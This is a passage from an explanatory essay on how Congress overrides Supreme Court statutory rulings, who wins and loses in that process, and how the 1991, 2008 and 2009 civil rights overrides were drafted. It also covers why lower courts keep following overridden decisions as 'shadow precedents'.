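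If Congress leaves a tax ruling alone, that is probably better evidence that the ruling is acceptable than it would be in other fields. A ruling that a committee has read and left in place is more likely to be acceptable than one that no legislator has looked at. Staudt and colleagues studied only tax, though, and few other fields have committees as powerful or as much money at stake in each case.

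### Winners and losers

Federal agencies do very well in the override process. Christiansen and Eskridge found that 70 per cent of overrides involved an agency, and that the agency's view prevailed in three-quarters of those. The government usually learns of a ruling at once because it takes part in most of the Court's statutory cases. It can also help draft the bill, and the president can threaten to veto any version it dislikes. The three-quarters figure covers only overrides that became law, so it excludes the government's successes in stopping others.

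Business representatives testified more often than anyone outside the executive branch, but they frequently lost, partly because they opposed civil rights laws on employment and sometimes testified on both sides. But a company that has won in the Supreme Court only needs Congress to do nothing. Christiansen and Eskridge note that business regulation makes up a much larger share of the Court's cases than of the overrides, which is consistent with companies keeping Congress from reconsidering many of their victories. This kind of success doesn't show up in a count of testimony, because a bill that never gets a hearing produces none.

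A Supreme Court ruling from June 2026 is a good test of how well companies can protect such a victory. It limited lawsuits by people who blame pesticides for their health problems, which immediately benefited Bayer and Syngenta, which were facing thousands of claims. Within days, on 29 June, Chellie Pingree, a Democrat from Maine, and Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, introduced an amendment to the federal pesticide law. It would again let people sue companies for failing to warn them of health risks, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news item *Congress Members Move To Override Court Ruling On Pesticide Protections* (2026).

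The people who lost from the pesticide ruling noticed it immediately and found sponsors in both parties. Most people who lose from a ruling don't get that far. They still have to get a bill through Congress against two large companies. Casey Burgat, who directs a legislative affairs program at George Washington University, told Roll Call that small, insecure majorities and polarization make it hard for Congress to use its powers against the Court. Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

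Christiansen and Eskridge found that, in the period they studied, women, racial minorities and people with disabilities lost in court and then won in Congress, most famously with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. This reversed the roles the Supreme Court had suggested in a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), which said that judges might need to protect minorities who cannot protect themselves in politics. Christiansen and Eskridge's explanation is that the civil rights and women's movements had changed American politics, so that legislators of both parties were willing to penalize discrimination.

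That success may not have lasted. Pregnant workers gained from the 2022 law, but Roll Call reports that Democrats have struggled for more than a decade to win Republican support for a new Voting Rights Act. They have wanted one since 2013, when a constitutional ruling disabled part of the old act. The Court has narrowed the old act several times since, most recently in 2026.

Prisoners and criminal defendants almost always lose when Congress overrides a ruling that affects them. All fifteen overrides on habeas corpus, the procedure by which prisoners challenge their detention in federal court, went against the prisoners. Some of the overridden rulings in criminal and prison law had already favored prosecutors or prisons, and Congress narrowed prisoners' rights still further. Prisoners hardly ever testified on these bills, although many affected them. The legal scholar William Stuntz described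 the politics of criminal law as "an auction, not a political compromise", with legislators bidding penalties up.

The evidence about poor people is thinner but mostly points the same way. In *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), the Court required the Social Security Administration to assess disabled children individually when deciding whether they qualified for benefits. Congress restored the agency's fixed categories in 1996, which simplified the program's administration and made benefits harder to get. Debtors are a partial exception, since they have done slightly better than creditors in bankruptcy overrides. But some debtors are companies, and creditors also have reasons to want a workable bankruptcy system.

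### Whether biased correction makes law worse

The record supports the claim that correction favors organized interests, as long as "organized" doesn't just mean "rich", because civil rights groups repeatedly beat business groups in Congress. The evidence that this bias makes the law worse is weaker.

*United States v. Santos* (2008) shows why one of the two claims can be true without the other. A federal statute makes it a crime to launder the "proceeds" of crime. Four justices thought this meant all the money taken in, four thought it meant only the profits, and the ninth thought the answer depended on the kind of crime. Lower courts struggled to apply the result. The next year Congress adopted the broader meaning, as prosecutors wanted. A powerful interest got its way and the law became harsher, but it also became much easier to apply. Christiansen and Eskridge judged that almost a quarter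 of all overrides replaced an unclear rule from the Court with a clear one.

Pluralists, who see politics as bargaining among competing groups, reply more broadly that lobbying groups also give Congress information. When these groups oppose one another, legislators hear about the costs of a proposal as well as its benefits. Christiansen and Eskridge found that about 54 per cent of overrides drew testimony from both supporters and opponents. The political scientist Jeb Barnes had earlier reached a similar conclusion from a sample of 100 overrides.

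The 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco is the kind of case pluralists have in mind. It followed thousands of pages of hearings, and some tobacco companies eventually supported it. In return, Congress barred the agency from banning tobacco products outright. A court could hardly have worked out such a compromise by interpreting the old statute.

This reply works well for tobacco or bankruptcy, where each side has the means to testify, but it doesn't help much with the other 46 per cent of overrides. In about a third of all cases only one side testified, usually the supporters, and in roughly 15 per cent none of the affected groups did. Some of those were small changes inside huge bills. For example, a 1981 budget act overrode a 1975 welfare ruling, and the researchers found no testimony about the override in any of the 77 hearings that committees published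 on the act. Laws on crime and prisons were overrepresented among the overrides with the least open debate.

Even with better hearings, correcting errors mostly on one side can also skew the errors that remain. Suppose the Court misreads twenty statutes on prisoners' rights, ten in favor of prisoners and ten against. Congress corrects five of the first ten and none of the others. Each correction improves the law, but the fifteen remaining errors now run two to one against prisoners instead of being evenly split.

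## Three statutes that reversed narrow readings

Congress passed three of the best-known overrides after workers lost discrimination cases in the Supreme Court: the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a 2008 act that amended the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, which followed in 2009. Christiansen and Eskridge class all three as restorative. The drafters used quite different techniques, some of which worked better than others.

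### The Civil Rights Act of 1991

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban covers disparate impact, where a requirement applies to everyone but excludes one group far more than others. Duke Power, which had long kept Black workers out of its better jobs, had begun requiring a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests. The Court ruled that an employer must show that such requirements relate to the job, even if it did not intend to discriminate.

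*Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989) made these claims much harder to win. At salmon canneries in Alaska, most of the unskilled workers were Filipino or Alaska Native, while most of the better-paid workers were white. The Court held, five to four, that the workers had to identify the particular practice that caused the gap. The company then only had to offer some evidence of a business reason for that practice, and the workers had to prove that the reason was inadequate.

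The burden of proof matters most when neither side has good evidence. Suppose a warehouse refuses to hire anyone under a certain height, which excludes most women, and nobody knows whether short people do the job any worse. The women win if the warehouse has to prove that the rule is necessary, but lose if they have to prove that it isn't.

The Court decided several other job discrimination cases against workers in the same few weeks of 1989. In one, it held that a civil rights law from 1866 did not cover racial harassment that happened after a worker was hired. This cluster of rulings is the main reason eight of the twelve decisions that Congress overrode in 1991 were so recent.

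Congress first passed a correction in 1990. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, arguing that employers would resort to racial quotas to avoid lawsuits, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. Much of the fight was over how to define "business necessity", the justification that an employer must prove. A strict definition might lead employers to see almost any imbalance in their workforce as a legal risk, while a loose one would leave *Wards Cove* in force in practice. After another year of negotiation, both chambers passed a compromise by large majorities, and Bush signed it in November 1991.

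The compromise put the burden of proof back on the employer, who must show that a practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress did not define either term, but wrote that it was codifying both as the Court had used them in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. But those decisions are inconsistent. *Griggs* itself worded the test in more than one way, and in a 1988 case four justices argued for much of what the Court adopted in *Wards Cove* a year later.

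Judges often consult committee reports and speeches when a phrase is unclear, so both sides had good reason to fill the record with their own interpretations. But the act allows courts to use only one short memorandum as legislative history on this subject, and that memorandum only repeats the reference to decisions before *Wards Cove*.

The deliberate vagueness let civil rights groups describe the act as a return to *Griggs* and Bush describe it as a bill without quotas, but it left courts to decide how necessary a business practice must be. Congress also kept part of *Wards Cove* by requiring workers to identify the particular practice they are challenging, unless they can show that the employer's decision-making cannot be separated into parts.

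It is hard to say how much the new wording on disparate impact changed the results of lawsuits, because the same act gave workers and their lawyers a reason to claim intentional discrimination instead. It introduced jury trials and larger damages for those claims.

### The ADA Amendments Act of 2008

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) bans discrimination against disabled people and requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for them. Title VII protects everyone, since everyone has a race and a sex, but under the ADA a worker first has to qualify as disabled. The law defines this as having "a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits one or more major life activities". People also qualify if they have a record of such an impairment or if others regard them as having one. Congress did not define "substantially limits".

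In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), United refused to hire twin sisters as pilots because it required better uncorrected vision. Their eyesight was 20/200 or worse without glasses and normal with them. The Court held that judges should assess people with whatever glasses, medicine or devices they use, so the sisters were not disabled. It also held that the sisters had not shown that United regarded them as disabled, because they had not shown that it mistakenly believed their eyesight substantially limited a major life activity. United could therefore reject them for poor eyesight and defend itself by arguing that their eyesight wasn't poor enough to count as a disability. Widiss (2015) points out in *Still Kickin’ After All These Years* that all three federal agencies responsible for the ADA had rejected the Court's view of corrective measures, and that several statements in the 1990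 committee reports had rejected it too.

*Toyota v. Williams* (2002) concerned a worker with carpal tunnel syndrome who had asked for changes to her duties at a car plant. The Court held that an impairment must prevent or severely restrict "activities that are of central importance to most people's daily lives", and that its effects must be permanent or long-term. It said the definition of disability needed a strict reading to create a "demanding standard".

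*Explaining “Not Disabled” Cases Ten Years After the ADAAA* (Porter, 2019) describes how lower courts went on to hold that people with diabetes, epilepsy, cancer and multiple sclerosis were not disabled. One court found that a man's cancer had not substantially limited him, although he had since died of it. Workers had to be impaired enough to count as disabled but still able to do the job.

Defendants won more than 90 per cent of ADA cases before 2008, and *Speculation about Judicial Outcomes under 2008 ADA Amendments* (Colker, 2010) attributes many of those wins to the strict definition of disability. *Accommodating Every Body* (Stein, Silvers and colleagues, 2014) cites surveys in which employers won 97.4 per cent of resolved cases in 2009 and 98.2 per cent in 2010, when many lawsuits still fell under the old law. These figures overstate the effect of the definition because they include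 workers who lost for other reasons. Employers may also have settled the strongest claims before a judge could rule.

Congress took more than nine years to override *Sutton*. An early bill would have dropped the words "substantially limits" and covered anyone with an impairment. Supporters said soldiers coming home from Iraq and Afghanistan might lose the law's protection because they managed well with a prosthetic limb. Disability and employers' groups eventually negotiated a version that kept the old phrase but changed how courts should read it. The House voted 402 to 17 for the reform, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent, and President George W. Bush signed it on 25 September 2008.

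The drafters of the *ADA Amendments Act of 2008* worked in layers:

- **Purpose.** Congress wrote that it was "reinstating a broad scope of protection". It added that courts should concentrate on whether employers had met their obligations, and that whether someone is disabled "should not demand extensive analysis".
- **Rejected decisions.** Congress named *Sutton* and *Toyota*, quoted the standards from *Toyota* that it was rejecting, and reinstated the reasoning of a 1987 decision with a broader view of who is "regarded as" disabled. It also criticized the definition used by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, and told the agency to revise it.
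- **Rules for judges.** Courts must read the definition broadly, "to the maximum extent permitted by the terms of this Act", and interpret "substantially limits" consistently with the findings and purposes.

The last of these instructions is cleverly drafted. Judges can ignore a statement of purpose by treating it as a preamble, but here a binding provision requires them to use it.

Under the act, judges must generally disregard the benefits of medicine, prosthetics and hearing aids when deciding whether someone is disabled. An illness that comes and goes counts as a disability if it would be substantially limiting when active. The act lists major life activities, such as walking and concentrating, and adds bodily functions such as digestion and normal cell growth. Including cell growth helps people with cancer, who no longer have to show that they struggle with an everyday task. The list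 isn't exhaustive, and Harned and McBride, in *The Amendments to the Americans with Disabilities Act*, expected further lawsuits over activities it leaves out, such as driving and using a computer.

The sisters in *Sutton* would still not be disabled under the main definition, because Congress made an exception for ordinary glasses and contact lenses. But Congress also required employers to show that any test of uncorrected vision is job-related and consistent with business necessity. United would now have to defend its eyesight rule, even though the law does not treat everyone who wears glasses as disabled.

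### What changed in court after 2008

Because the act did not cover earlier events, federal courts spent several years deciding some cases under the old law and others under the new one. *An Empirical Analysis of Case Outcomes Under the ADA Amendments Act* (Befort, 2013) compares the two using every reported summary judgment ruling in an ADA employment case from January 2010 to April 2013. In a summary judgment, the judge decides without a trial because the facts that matter are not in dispute. Under the new law, employers won a significantly smaller share of rulings on whether the worker was disabled.

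The design is good because the same courts applied both laws in the same years. It may understate the change, since people with milder conditions now had a reason to sue, and their cases would have been harder to win.

*A Promising Start*, a 2013 review by the National Council on Disability, a federal agency, found a similar pattern in early decisions under the new law. It concluded that the act had dramatically improved plaintiffs' success in establishing a disability, although many still lost on other grounds.

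Later results were less encouraging. Porter had found only a handful of wrong decisions up to the end of 2013. She then read all 976 decisions from 2014 to 2018 that dealt with the definition of disability, and concluded that in 210 of them (about 22 per cent) the court had wrongly found that the plaintiff was not disabled. That count depends on her judgment of each case, and an employer's lawyer would probably have counted fewer. She also did not count cases in which the court wrongly found that the plaintiff was disabled. In *Troubling Trends* (2025), she reports that many courts were still misapplying the act, or not citing it at all, in 2019–2023.

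The amendments also shifted some of the argument to another ADA requirement, that the plaintiff be "qualified", meaning able to perform the essential functions of the job with or without accommodation. Befort found that courts ruled on this question more often under the new law and were more likely to find the worker unqualified. Workers still gained more on the question of whether they had a disability than they lost on whether they were qualified.

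In Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Charles Sullivan describes Michelle Travis's research on the advice management law firms gave after 2008. The firms saw the same opening and told employers to rewrite job descriptions so that almost everything counted as an essential function, even tolerating noise or heat. In one case, a court accepted that lifting 40 pounds was an essential function. Travis argues that the function was lifting, and that the employer should have had to justify the 40 pounds.

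Befort reads the shift as a sign of judges' continuing unease about disability claims. That seems plausible, though some of the shift would have happened anyway, because cases that no longer end at the definition of disability have to be decided on other grounds.

### The Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009

Lilly Ledbetter was a supervisor at a Goodyear tire plant in Alabama. By the end of 1997, she was the only woman in her position and earned $3,727 a month, while the lowest-paid man earned $4,286. A jury found that Goodyear had discriminated against her. But Title VII generally requires workers to file a charge with the EEOC within 180 or 300 days after the unlawful practice "occurred", and Ledbetter had 180 days.

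In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against Lilly Ledbetter, holding that the unlawful practice was the original decision about her pay. Later paychecks reduced by that decision did not start a new filing period. A worker who missed the deadline could therefore earn less for years without being able to sue under Title VII over the original decision. The Equal Pay Act has a different deadline, but it covers only pay differences between men and women.

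Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that pay discrimination rarely looks like a single event. Workers often don't know what their colleagues earn, and a small gap in the first year may not seem worth a lawsuit. By the time the gap is large enough to notice, the deadline has passed. Ginsburg ended by inviting Congress to correct the Court's "parsimonious reading" of Title VII.

The House passed a bill about two months after the ruling, but Senate Republicans blocked it with a filibuster in April 2008. The elections that November gave Democrats the presidency and more seats in the Senate. Congress passed the bill in January 2009, and President Barack Obama signed it exactly 20 months after the ruling. A partisan correction can be quick if an election happens to come at the right time. The override of *Sutton* took more than five times as long, although hardly anyone in Congress voted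 against it.

Under the act, an unlawful pay practice occurs when an employer adopts a discriminatory decision, when a worker becomes subject to it, and each time the worker receives pay affected by it. Each affected paycheck therefore restarts the filing period. But workers can recover back pay for at most the two years before they file.

The new deadline solved the problem in Ledbetter's case, but the act also covers any "other practice" that affects pay, and Congress did not define that phrase. In 2010 two federal appeals courts held that refusing to promote someone was not such a practice, even though a promotion usually brings a raise.

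### Comparing the drafting techniques

All three acts change a rule and name at least one decision that Congress disliked. They differ mainly in how specific the new rule is and how much guidance they give judges on interpreting it.

| | 1991 act | 2008 act | 2009 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the ruling | About 2½ years (*Wards Cove*) | More than 9 years (*Sutton*), nearly 7 (*Toyota*) | 20 months |
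| Main change | Employer must prove business necessity | Many more conditions count as disabilities | Each affected paycheck restarts the deadline |
| Instructions to judges | Follow decisions before *Wards Cove* and use only one memorandum as legislative history | Read the definition broadly and in line with the stated purposes | No comparable instruction |
| Left unclear | How necessary a practice must be | Whether a temporary impairment can count | What "other practice" covers |

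A specific rule, like the one from 2009, is the easiest for courts to apply. A judge only needs to look at the date of the last affected paycheck, and the judge's views on equal pay hardly matter. But such a rule does little for cases the drafters didn't foresee.

Ledbetter's case shows the danger of overriding a decision too narrowly. In 1989 the Court held that the deadline for challenging a discriminatory seniority system ran from the day the employer adopted it. Congress overrode that decision in 1991, but only for seniority systems. The majority in *Ledbetter* relied on the 1989 decision's reasoning and noted that Congress had changed the law only for the situation in that case. A broader correction in 1991 might have made the 2009 act unnecessary.

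Christiansen and Eskridge warn that adding a specific protection to one law can weaken similar laws. In the 1991 act, Congress also made it easier to prove that race or sex had influenced an employer's decision, but it changed only Title VII. *Communication Breakdown* says that a House committee expected courts to read other discrimination laws in the same way. Because Congress had not also amended the age discrimination law, the Supreme Court later decided that Congress had chosen to treat age discrimination differently. The drafters in 2009 avoided this problem by writing the paycheck rule into the laws on age and disability too.

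Naming a rejected decision warns judges and lawyers much more clearly, but it shows them only what Congress opposes. The 1991 act's reference to *Wards Cove* had this weakness. Everyone knew that Congress wanted the law as it had been before June 1989, but people disagreed about what that law was.

The 2008 act probably conveys its purpose best, because Congress named the two decisions whose reasoning it rejected and explained what should replace that reasoning. The best evidence is Widiss's finding that annual citations to *Sutton* fell from 286 in 2008 to 131 in 2012, while those to *Toyota* fell from 303 to 122. Citations to overridden decisions usually fall very little, and drops this large are more typical of decisions that the Court itself has overruled. Widiss suggests that naming the two decisions in the statute may have made the difference. In her larger study with Brian Broughman,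 citations also fell further after overrides in which Congress expressed its disapproval more explicitly.

These are only correlations. The 2008 act also got a lot of publicity, and when Congress names a decision, it has usually made a large change to the law. We can't tell how much the names, the new rules and newspaper coverage each contributed to the fall.

Judges also continued to make mistakes about the "regarded as" test, even though Congress had clearly rejected *Sutton* on that point and written a new standard. This is probably partly because Congress kept the familiar definition, which mentions being regarded as having "such an impairment", and put the new test in a separate paragraph further down. A judge who remembered the old rule could read the definition and see no change. If drafters want courts to stop using a test, it probably helps to remove the words that courts associate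 with it.

### Restoring an old meaning or writing a new one

Calling an override a restoration helps legislators politically, because they can say they are keeping an old promise and blame the Court for any new burden on employers. But the 2008 Congress was a different body from the 1990 Congress, and its account of what the earlier one intended could simply describe what it wanted in 2008.

The ADA amendments give critics considerable support. The Congressional Research Service (2008) notes that the Court in *Sutton* emphasized the original law's finding that some 43 million Americans had disabilities. Far more people than that have a condition that glasses or medicine can correct, so the Court reasoned that the 1990 Congress could not have meant to cover them all. Congress deleted the number in 2008. It would have had less need to remove this evidence against the broad reading if that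 reading had been obvious all along.

Cox (2016), in *Reasonable Accommodations and the ADA Amendments' Overlooked Potential*, identifies a distinction that the amendments introduced. Since 2009, a person whose impairment doesn't limit any major life activity, perhaps someone with mild seasonal allergies, can bring most kinds of ADA claim, provided the impairment is not both short-lived and minor. But people in this group cannot demand reasonable accommodations, a restriction that supporters accepted to get the bill passed. Before the amendments, some courts had allowed accommodations for workers whose employers wrongly regarded them as disabled. Although the act's title promised to restore the law, Congress therefore widened it in one respect and narrowed it in another.

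Other parts of the 2008 act are much easier to defend as restorations. The 1990 committee reports and the agencies' early interpretations support the rule on medicine and devices. Senator Tom Harkin, the original ADA's main sponsor in the Senate, also introduced the bill that became the 2008 act, and he is at least a good witness to what the original law's supporters had wanted. Before *Wards Cove*, courts had generally required employers to prove business necessity, so the part of the 1991 act that restored this requirement was close to a true restoration. The paycheck rule of 2009 is more open to dispute. The EEOC and several appeals courts had followed something like it before *Ledbetter*, but the majority in that case could point to the short deadline as evidence that Congress wanted workers to complain promptly.

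A single restorative override can therefore correct a misreading, settle an old dispute and introduce a new policy. Christiansen and Eskridge classify each act by what it mainly does, which is reasonable for counting overrides. Anyone using these acts as examples of error correction needs to check each provision for evidence of the earlier meaning beyond the later Congress's own account.

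## Courts that keep following overridden decisions

Lower courts soon stop relying on a decision when the Supreme Court overrules it, but when Congress overrides a decision, they often keep citing it much as before. Widiss (2009), in *Shadow Precedents and the Separation of Powers*, introduced the term "shadow precedent" for an overridden decision that courts still apply or cite as good law. Lower courts handle almost all federal cases (Bradley and Grove 2025, *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts*), so an amendment changes very little if they don't apply it.

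When Congress overrides a decision by amending a statute, the old opinion stays in the law reports and databases. Each judge has to find the amendment and work out how much of the decision it displaces, and judges make mistakes at both steps.

### Citations after an override

Widiss and Broughman (2017), in *After the Override*, were the first to test whether an override works as well as an overruling. They compared Supreme Court decisions that Congress had overridden with decisions that the Court itself had overruled, and with a control group of decisions that were similar in subject, age and other respects but had been neither overridden nor overruled. All the overrides and overrulings took place between 1985 and 2011, and the overrides came from Christiansen and Eskridge's list.

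For each decision, they counted how often other courts cited it, generally from five years before the change to ten years after. They subtracted negative citations, such as warnings that the decision was no longer good law, from positive and neutral ones. If twelve courts cited a decision in one year, two of them to warn against it, its net citations for that year would be ten minus two, or eight.

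Decisions lose citations as they age, so a fall after an override proves little by itself. The researchers therefore used differences-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If net citations to overridden decisions fell by 20 per cent and those to the controls by 18 per cent, the overrides would account for only two percentage points of the fall.

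Net citations to the overruled decisions dropped rapidly, but citations to the overridden decisions declined so gradually that, on average, they were almost indistinguishable from those to the control decisions. Ten years after the override, courts still widely cited most of the overridden decisions as controlling.

Widiss and Broughman checked several possible innocent explanations for this. An override usually covers only later events, so for a while judges are right to apply the old decision to older disputes. To allow for this delay, the researchers left out the year of the change and the two years after it, and moving that cutoff did not alter the general result. They also tested whether the difference arose because overrulings are more thorough than overrides. They scored how completely and how explicitly each change rejected the old decision, and at every level, citations to overruled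 decisions fell further than citations to overridden ones.

They also accounted for the possibility that Congress had changed only one of the several points a decision usually settles. Legal publishers summarize each point in a headnote, and the research service Lexis records which headnotes later courts cite. For a random subset of decisions, the researchers looked only at the headnotes that the override or overruling had displaced. Citations to these headnotes fell noticeably after an override, though much less than after an overruling. So courts do respond to overrides to some extent, which the averages for whole decisions partly hide.

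Citation counts cannot show that any particular citation was a mistake. A judge may cite an overridden decision for a point that Congress did not change, or to explain the history of the law. The comparison with overruled decisions is still informative, because judges have the same legitimate reasons to cite those.

Citations to overridden decisions fell faster after restorative overrides than after updating ones. If judges were defying Congress, we would expect the reverse, because in a restorative override Congress tells the Court it was wrong. The researchers also found no sign that judges' ideology was the main cause. They concluded that judges probably either don't know about many overrides or can't tell what the overrides changed.

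### Why judges miss the amendment

Lawyers and judges check whether a decision is still good law by looking for warning flags on Westlaw or Lexis. The staff who add the flags mostly look at what later courts have written about the decision. They generally add a warning immediately when the Supreme Court overrules a case, but when Congress overrides one, they usually wait until a court says that the statute has changed.

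Westlaw's most serious warning, the red flag, is even harder to get. A court at the same level or higher must indicate that the decision has lost its authority, so only the Supreme Court can trigger a red flag for a Supreme Court decision. Westlaw's protocols make an exception for statutes that reject a decision by name, but Widiss found that Westlaw did not always follow those protocols.

In *Communication Breakdown*, Widiss reports that overridden decisions went more than four years on average before receiving any flag. Only about 20 per cent had a red flag, and the share was much the same when she checked again in 2019, although the first flag may now come sooner. Many decisions displaced by restorative overrides get a flag within months, but those displaced by updating overrides often go years without one, and some may never get one.

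Lawyers depend on the flag to learn about the amendment, but the flag appears only after a judge has learned about it another way. The first judge to find it usually needs a lawyer who has read the current statute from the beginning.

Christiansen and Eskridge used Westlaw's flags to find many of the overrides on their list, and Widiss and Broughman drew their sample from that list. Both studies therefore probably miss overrides that no court has noticed, which would make overrides in general look more effective than they are.

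Some remedies would take little effort. Judges could state in their opinions that an amendment has superseded a decision, which should lead citation services to flag it. Widiss also suggests that the Congressional Research Service or federal agencies compile lists of overridden decisions. Congress could name more of the decisions it overrides in its statutes, but it can hardly list every ruling that a new bankruptcy code displaces, and judges might assume that any ruling left off the list survives.

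### Mistakes under the ADA Amendments Act

The ADA Amendments Act of 2008 should have been hard to miss, since it was widely publicized and named the two main decisions it rejected. Widiss found that many lower courts were applying it properly, but that others followed the old decisions on points Congress had undeniably changed. Her examples come from 2013 to 2015 and concern events after the act took effect in January 2009.

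Some of these courts did not mention the act at all. They applied the old test as if Congress had done nothing.

Other courts cited the act and recognized that it had displaced part of the old case law, but wrongly treated the part they needed as still valid. A court might recognize that Congress had rejected a Supreme Court decision but still follow an appeals court ruling based on it. This happened often with the "regarded as" test. By 2008 lower courts had spent years building on *Sutton* and *Toyota*, and no statute could have named all the resulting rulings.

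Widiss assumes that in many of these cases the lawyers had also used the old standard in their briefs. Some of the people the new standard would have helped had no lawyer. The mistake did not always change the result, because the plaintiff might have lost for another reason. But in several instances other courts cited the mistaken opinion and repeated its reasoning, so an overridden reading can spread to new decisions after Congress has corrected it.

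Widiss infers that mistakes are probably common after less prominent overrides too. That seems likely, although the definition of disability is unusually complicated and some simpler amendments may have led to fewer mistakes.

### How much of the old decision survives

A judge who has read an override carefully may still not know how far it reaches. In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a disability plan could exclude pregnancy without discriminating by sex. It reasoned that the plan divided employees into pregnant women and nonpregnant people, and the second group included women. Congress overrode the decision in 1978 by defining sex discrimination to include discrimination based on "pregnancy, childbirth, or related medical conditions."

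Lower courts later had to decide whether an employer could penalize a woman for breastfeeding. Several held that breastfeeding was not a "related medical condition" under the 1978 law, and then used *Gilbert* to decide whether penalizing it was sex discrimination in the ordinary sense. A federal trial court in New York relied on *Gilbert* to reject such a claim in 1999, even though the Supreme Court had explained in 1983 that Congress had rejected its reasoning as well as its result. Some later decisions, including one by a federal appeals court in 2013, have treated breastfeeding as covered by the law's wording.

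### From Price Waterhouse to Gross and Nassar

An override can also cause trouble under statutes that Congress did not amend. *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) concerned employers with mixed motives. Suppose a firm refuses to promote a 60-year-old woman partly because of bias and partly because of her poor sales. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion, which most courts treated as controlling, required her to have direct evidence that bias was a "substantial" factor. The firm could still escape liability by proving that it would have refused her anyway.

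In 1991 Congress amended Title VII so that a plaintiff has to show only that bias was "a motivating factor" in the employer's decision. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, it is still liable, but the court cannot award the plaintiff damages or a promotion.

The age discrimination law, like Title VII, forbids employers to act "because of" a protected characteristic, but Congress did not add the new rule to it. Most appeals courts kept using *Price Waterhouse* for age claims and for retaliation claims, in which workers say their employer punished them for complaining about discrimination. Courts disagreed about disability claims.

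In 1997, one appeals court noted that courts had long borrowed the rules for discrimination claims when deciding retaliation claims, so Congress might have assumed that they would borrow the new rule too. The judges nevertheless applied *Price Waterhouse* because the amendment mentioned only discrimination.

In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected both standards for age claims against private employers. It held that workers must prove their employer would not have acted but for their age, and that the employer never has to prove it would have made the same decision anyway. The Court treated Congress's failure to amend the age law as a deliberate choice. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), it applied the same standard to retaliation claims under Title VII.

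| Standard | What the worker must prove | If the employer would have done the same anyway |
|---|---|---|
| *Price Waterhouse* (1989) | Bias was a substantial factor | The employer wins if it proves this |
| 1991 amendment, for most Title VII discrimination claims | Bias was a motivating factor | The employer is liable, but owes no damages |
| *Gross* (2009) and *Nassar* (2013) | The employer would not have acted without the unlawful motive | The worker cannot meet the burden of proof |

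The woman in the example could now win her claim about sex and lose her claim about age, even with equally strong evidence of bias for both. Her age claim is also harder to prove than it was before *Gross*, when most courts would at least have made the firm prove that it would have refused her regardless of her age.

The Court might have abandoned *Price Waterhouse* in age cases even without the 1991 amendment, since the majority in *Gross* also thought the decision was hard to apply. But the amendment gave the majority a strong argument for treating the two laws differently. The Court's reasoning makes every override risky for similar laws that Congress does not amend.

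Widiss argues that the Court's inference ignores how Congress works. Courts use Title VII as a model for laws on housing and education as well as employment, and legislators cannot easily find and amend every statute with similar words. This is a good general argument, but it is weaker in *Gross* because Congress had amended other parts of the age law in the same 1991 act, so the similar wording there would have been easy to find.

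### Lorance and a contrary example

In *Lorance v. AT&T Technologies* (1989), the Court held that a group of women had challenged a seniority system too late. They had challenged it soon after it led to layoffs, but several years after the company adopted it. Congress overrode the decision in 1991, but the Court still relied on it in *Ledbetter*.

The override mentioned only seniority systems. But the bill's Senate sponsors wrote in a memorandum that some lower courts had begun to apply *Lorance* to other disputes, such as those over promotions, and that the legislation should be read as disapproving of this. The House had passed broader wording that would have covered those disputes directly, but Congress left it out of the final act.

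Lower courts went on citing *Lorance*, sometimes without mentioning the override. The *Ledbetter* majority addressed the override in a footnote, noting that Congress had described the 1991 act as "expanding" civil rights laws, which suggested that *Lorance* had read the original law correctly. An earlier version of the bill had said "restoring". The change came from a Republican counterproposal during the negotiations, so a word chosen in a political compromise helped courts keep relying on *Lorance*.

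A year after *Ledbetter*, the Court took the opposite approach to another part of the same act. That part overrode *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union* (1989), the ruling on racial harassment under the civil rights law of 1866, but did not mention retaliation. In *CBOCS West v. Humphries* (2008), the Court held that the 1866 law covered retaliation. It treated the override as having nullified *Patterson* and went back to the broader decisions that came before *Patterson*.

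Widiss calls the courts' approach to overrides ad hoc, and these two cases support her. The same statement about "expanding" the law introduced both overrides, but the Court gave it weight only in *Ledbetter*.

### Ignorance and resistance

The justices in *Ledbetter* and *Gross* knew about the 1991 act, so poor databases cannot explain those decisions. According to Widiss, a 2004 study by Jeb Barnes found that judges often still disagreed widely after an override, and more often in areas of law that divide the political parties. Widiss suggested in 2009 that shadow precedents may let judges resist Congress without openly breaking the rules.

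The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that citations fall faster after restorative overrides. Most citations probably come from routine lower court cases, where the lawyers and the judge may never have heard of the amendment. Disagreement among judges is easier to see when everyone knows about the amendment and argues about what it means. A famous override could therefore reduce citations quickly and still leave judges divided over cases that its text does not clearly cover. Christiansen and Eskridge's figures on slow flagging fit the idea that lawyers and judges in routine cases may not know about an amendment, but they don't show what judges do once they know.

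Judges can also follow a shadow precedent out of caution. A lower court must follow a Supreme Court decision unless Congress has clearly changed the law, and its judges are more likely to worry about a higher court reversing them than about Congress overriding them. If an amendment is unclear, following the old decision will seem safer.

### Two presumptions and a textualist objection

Widiss proposes that when Congress overrides a decision, courts should presume it has rejected the decision's reasoning as well as its result. They would also presume that similar wording in other statutes now has the meaning Congress endorsed, if it can reasonably be read that way. Lower courts could then interpret the original statute afresh instead of having to follow the overridden reading.

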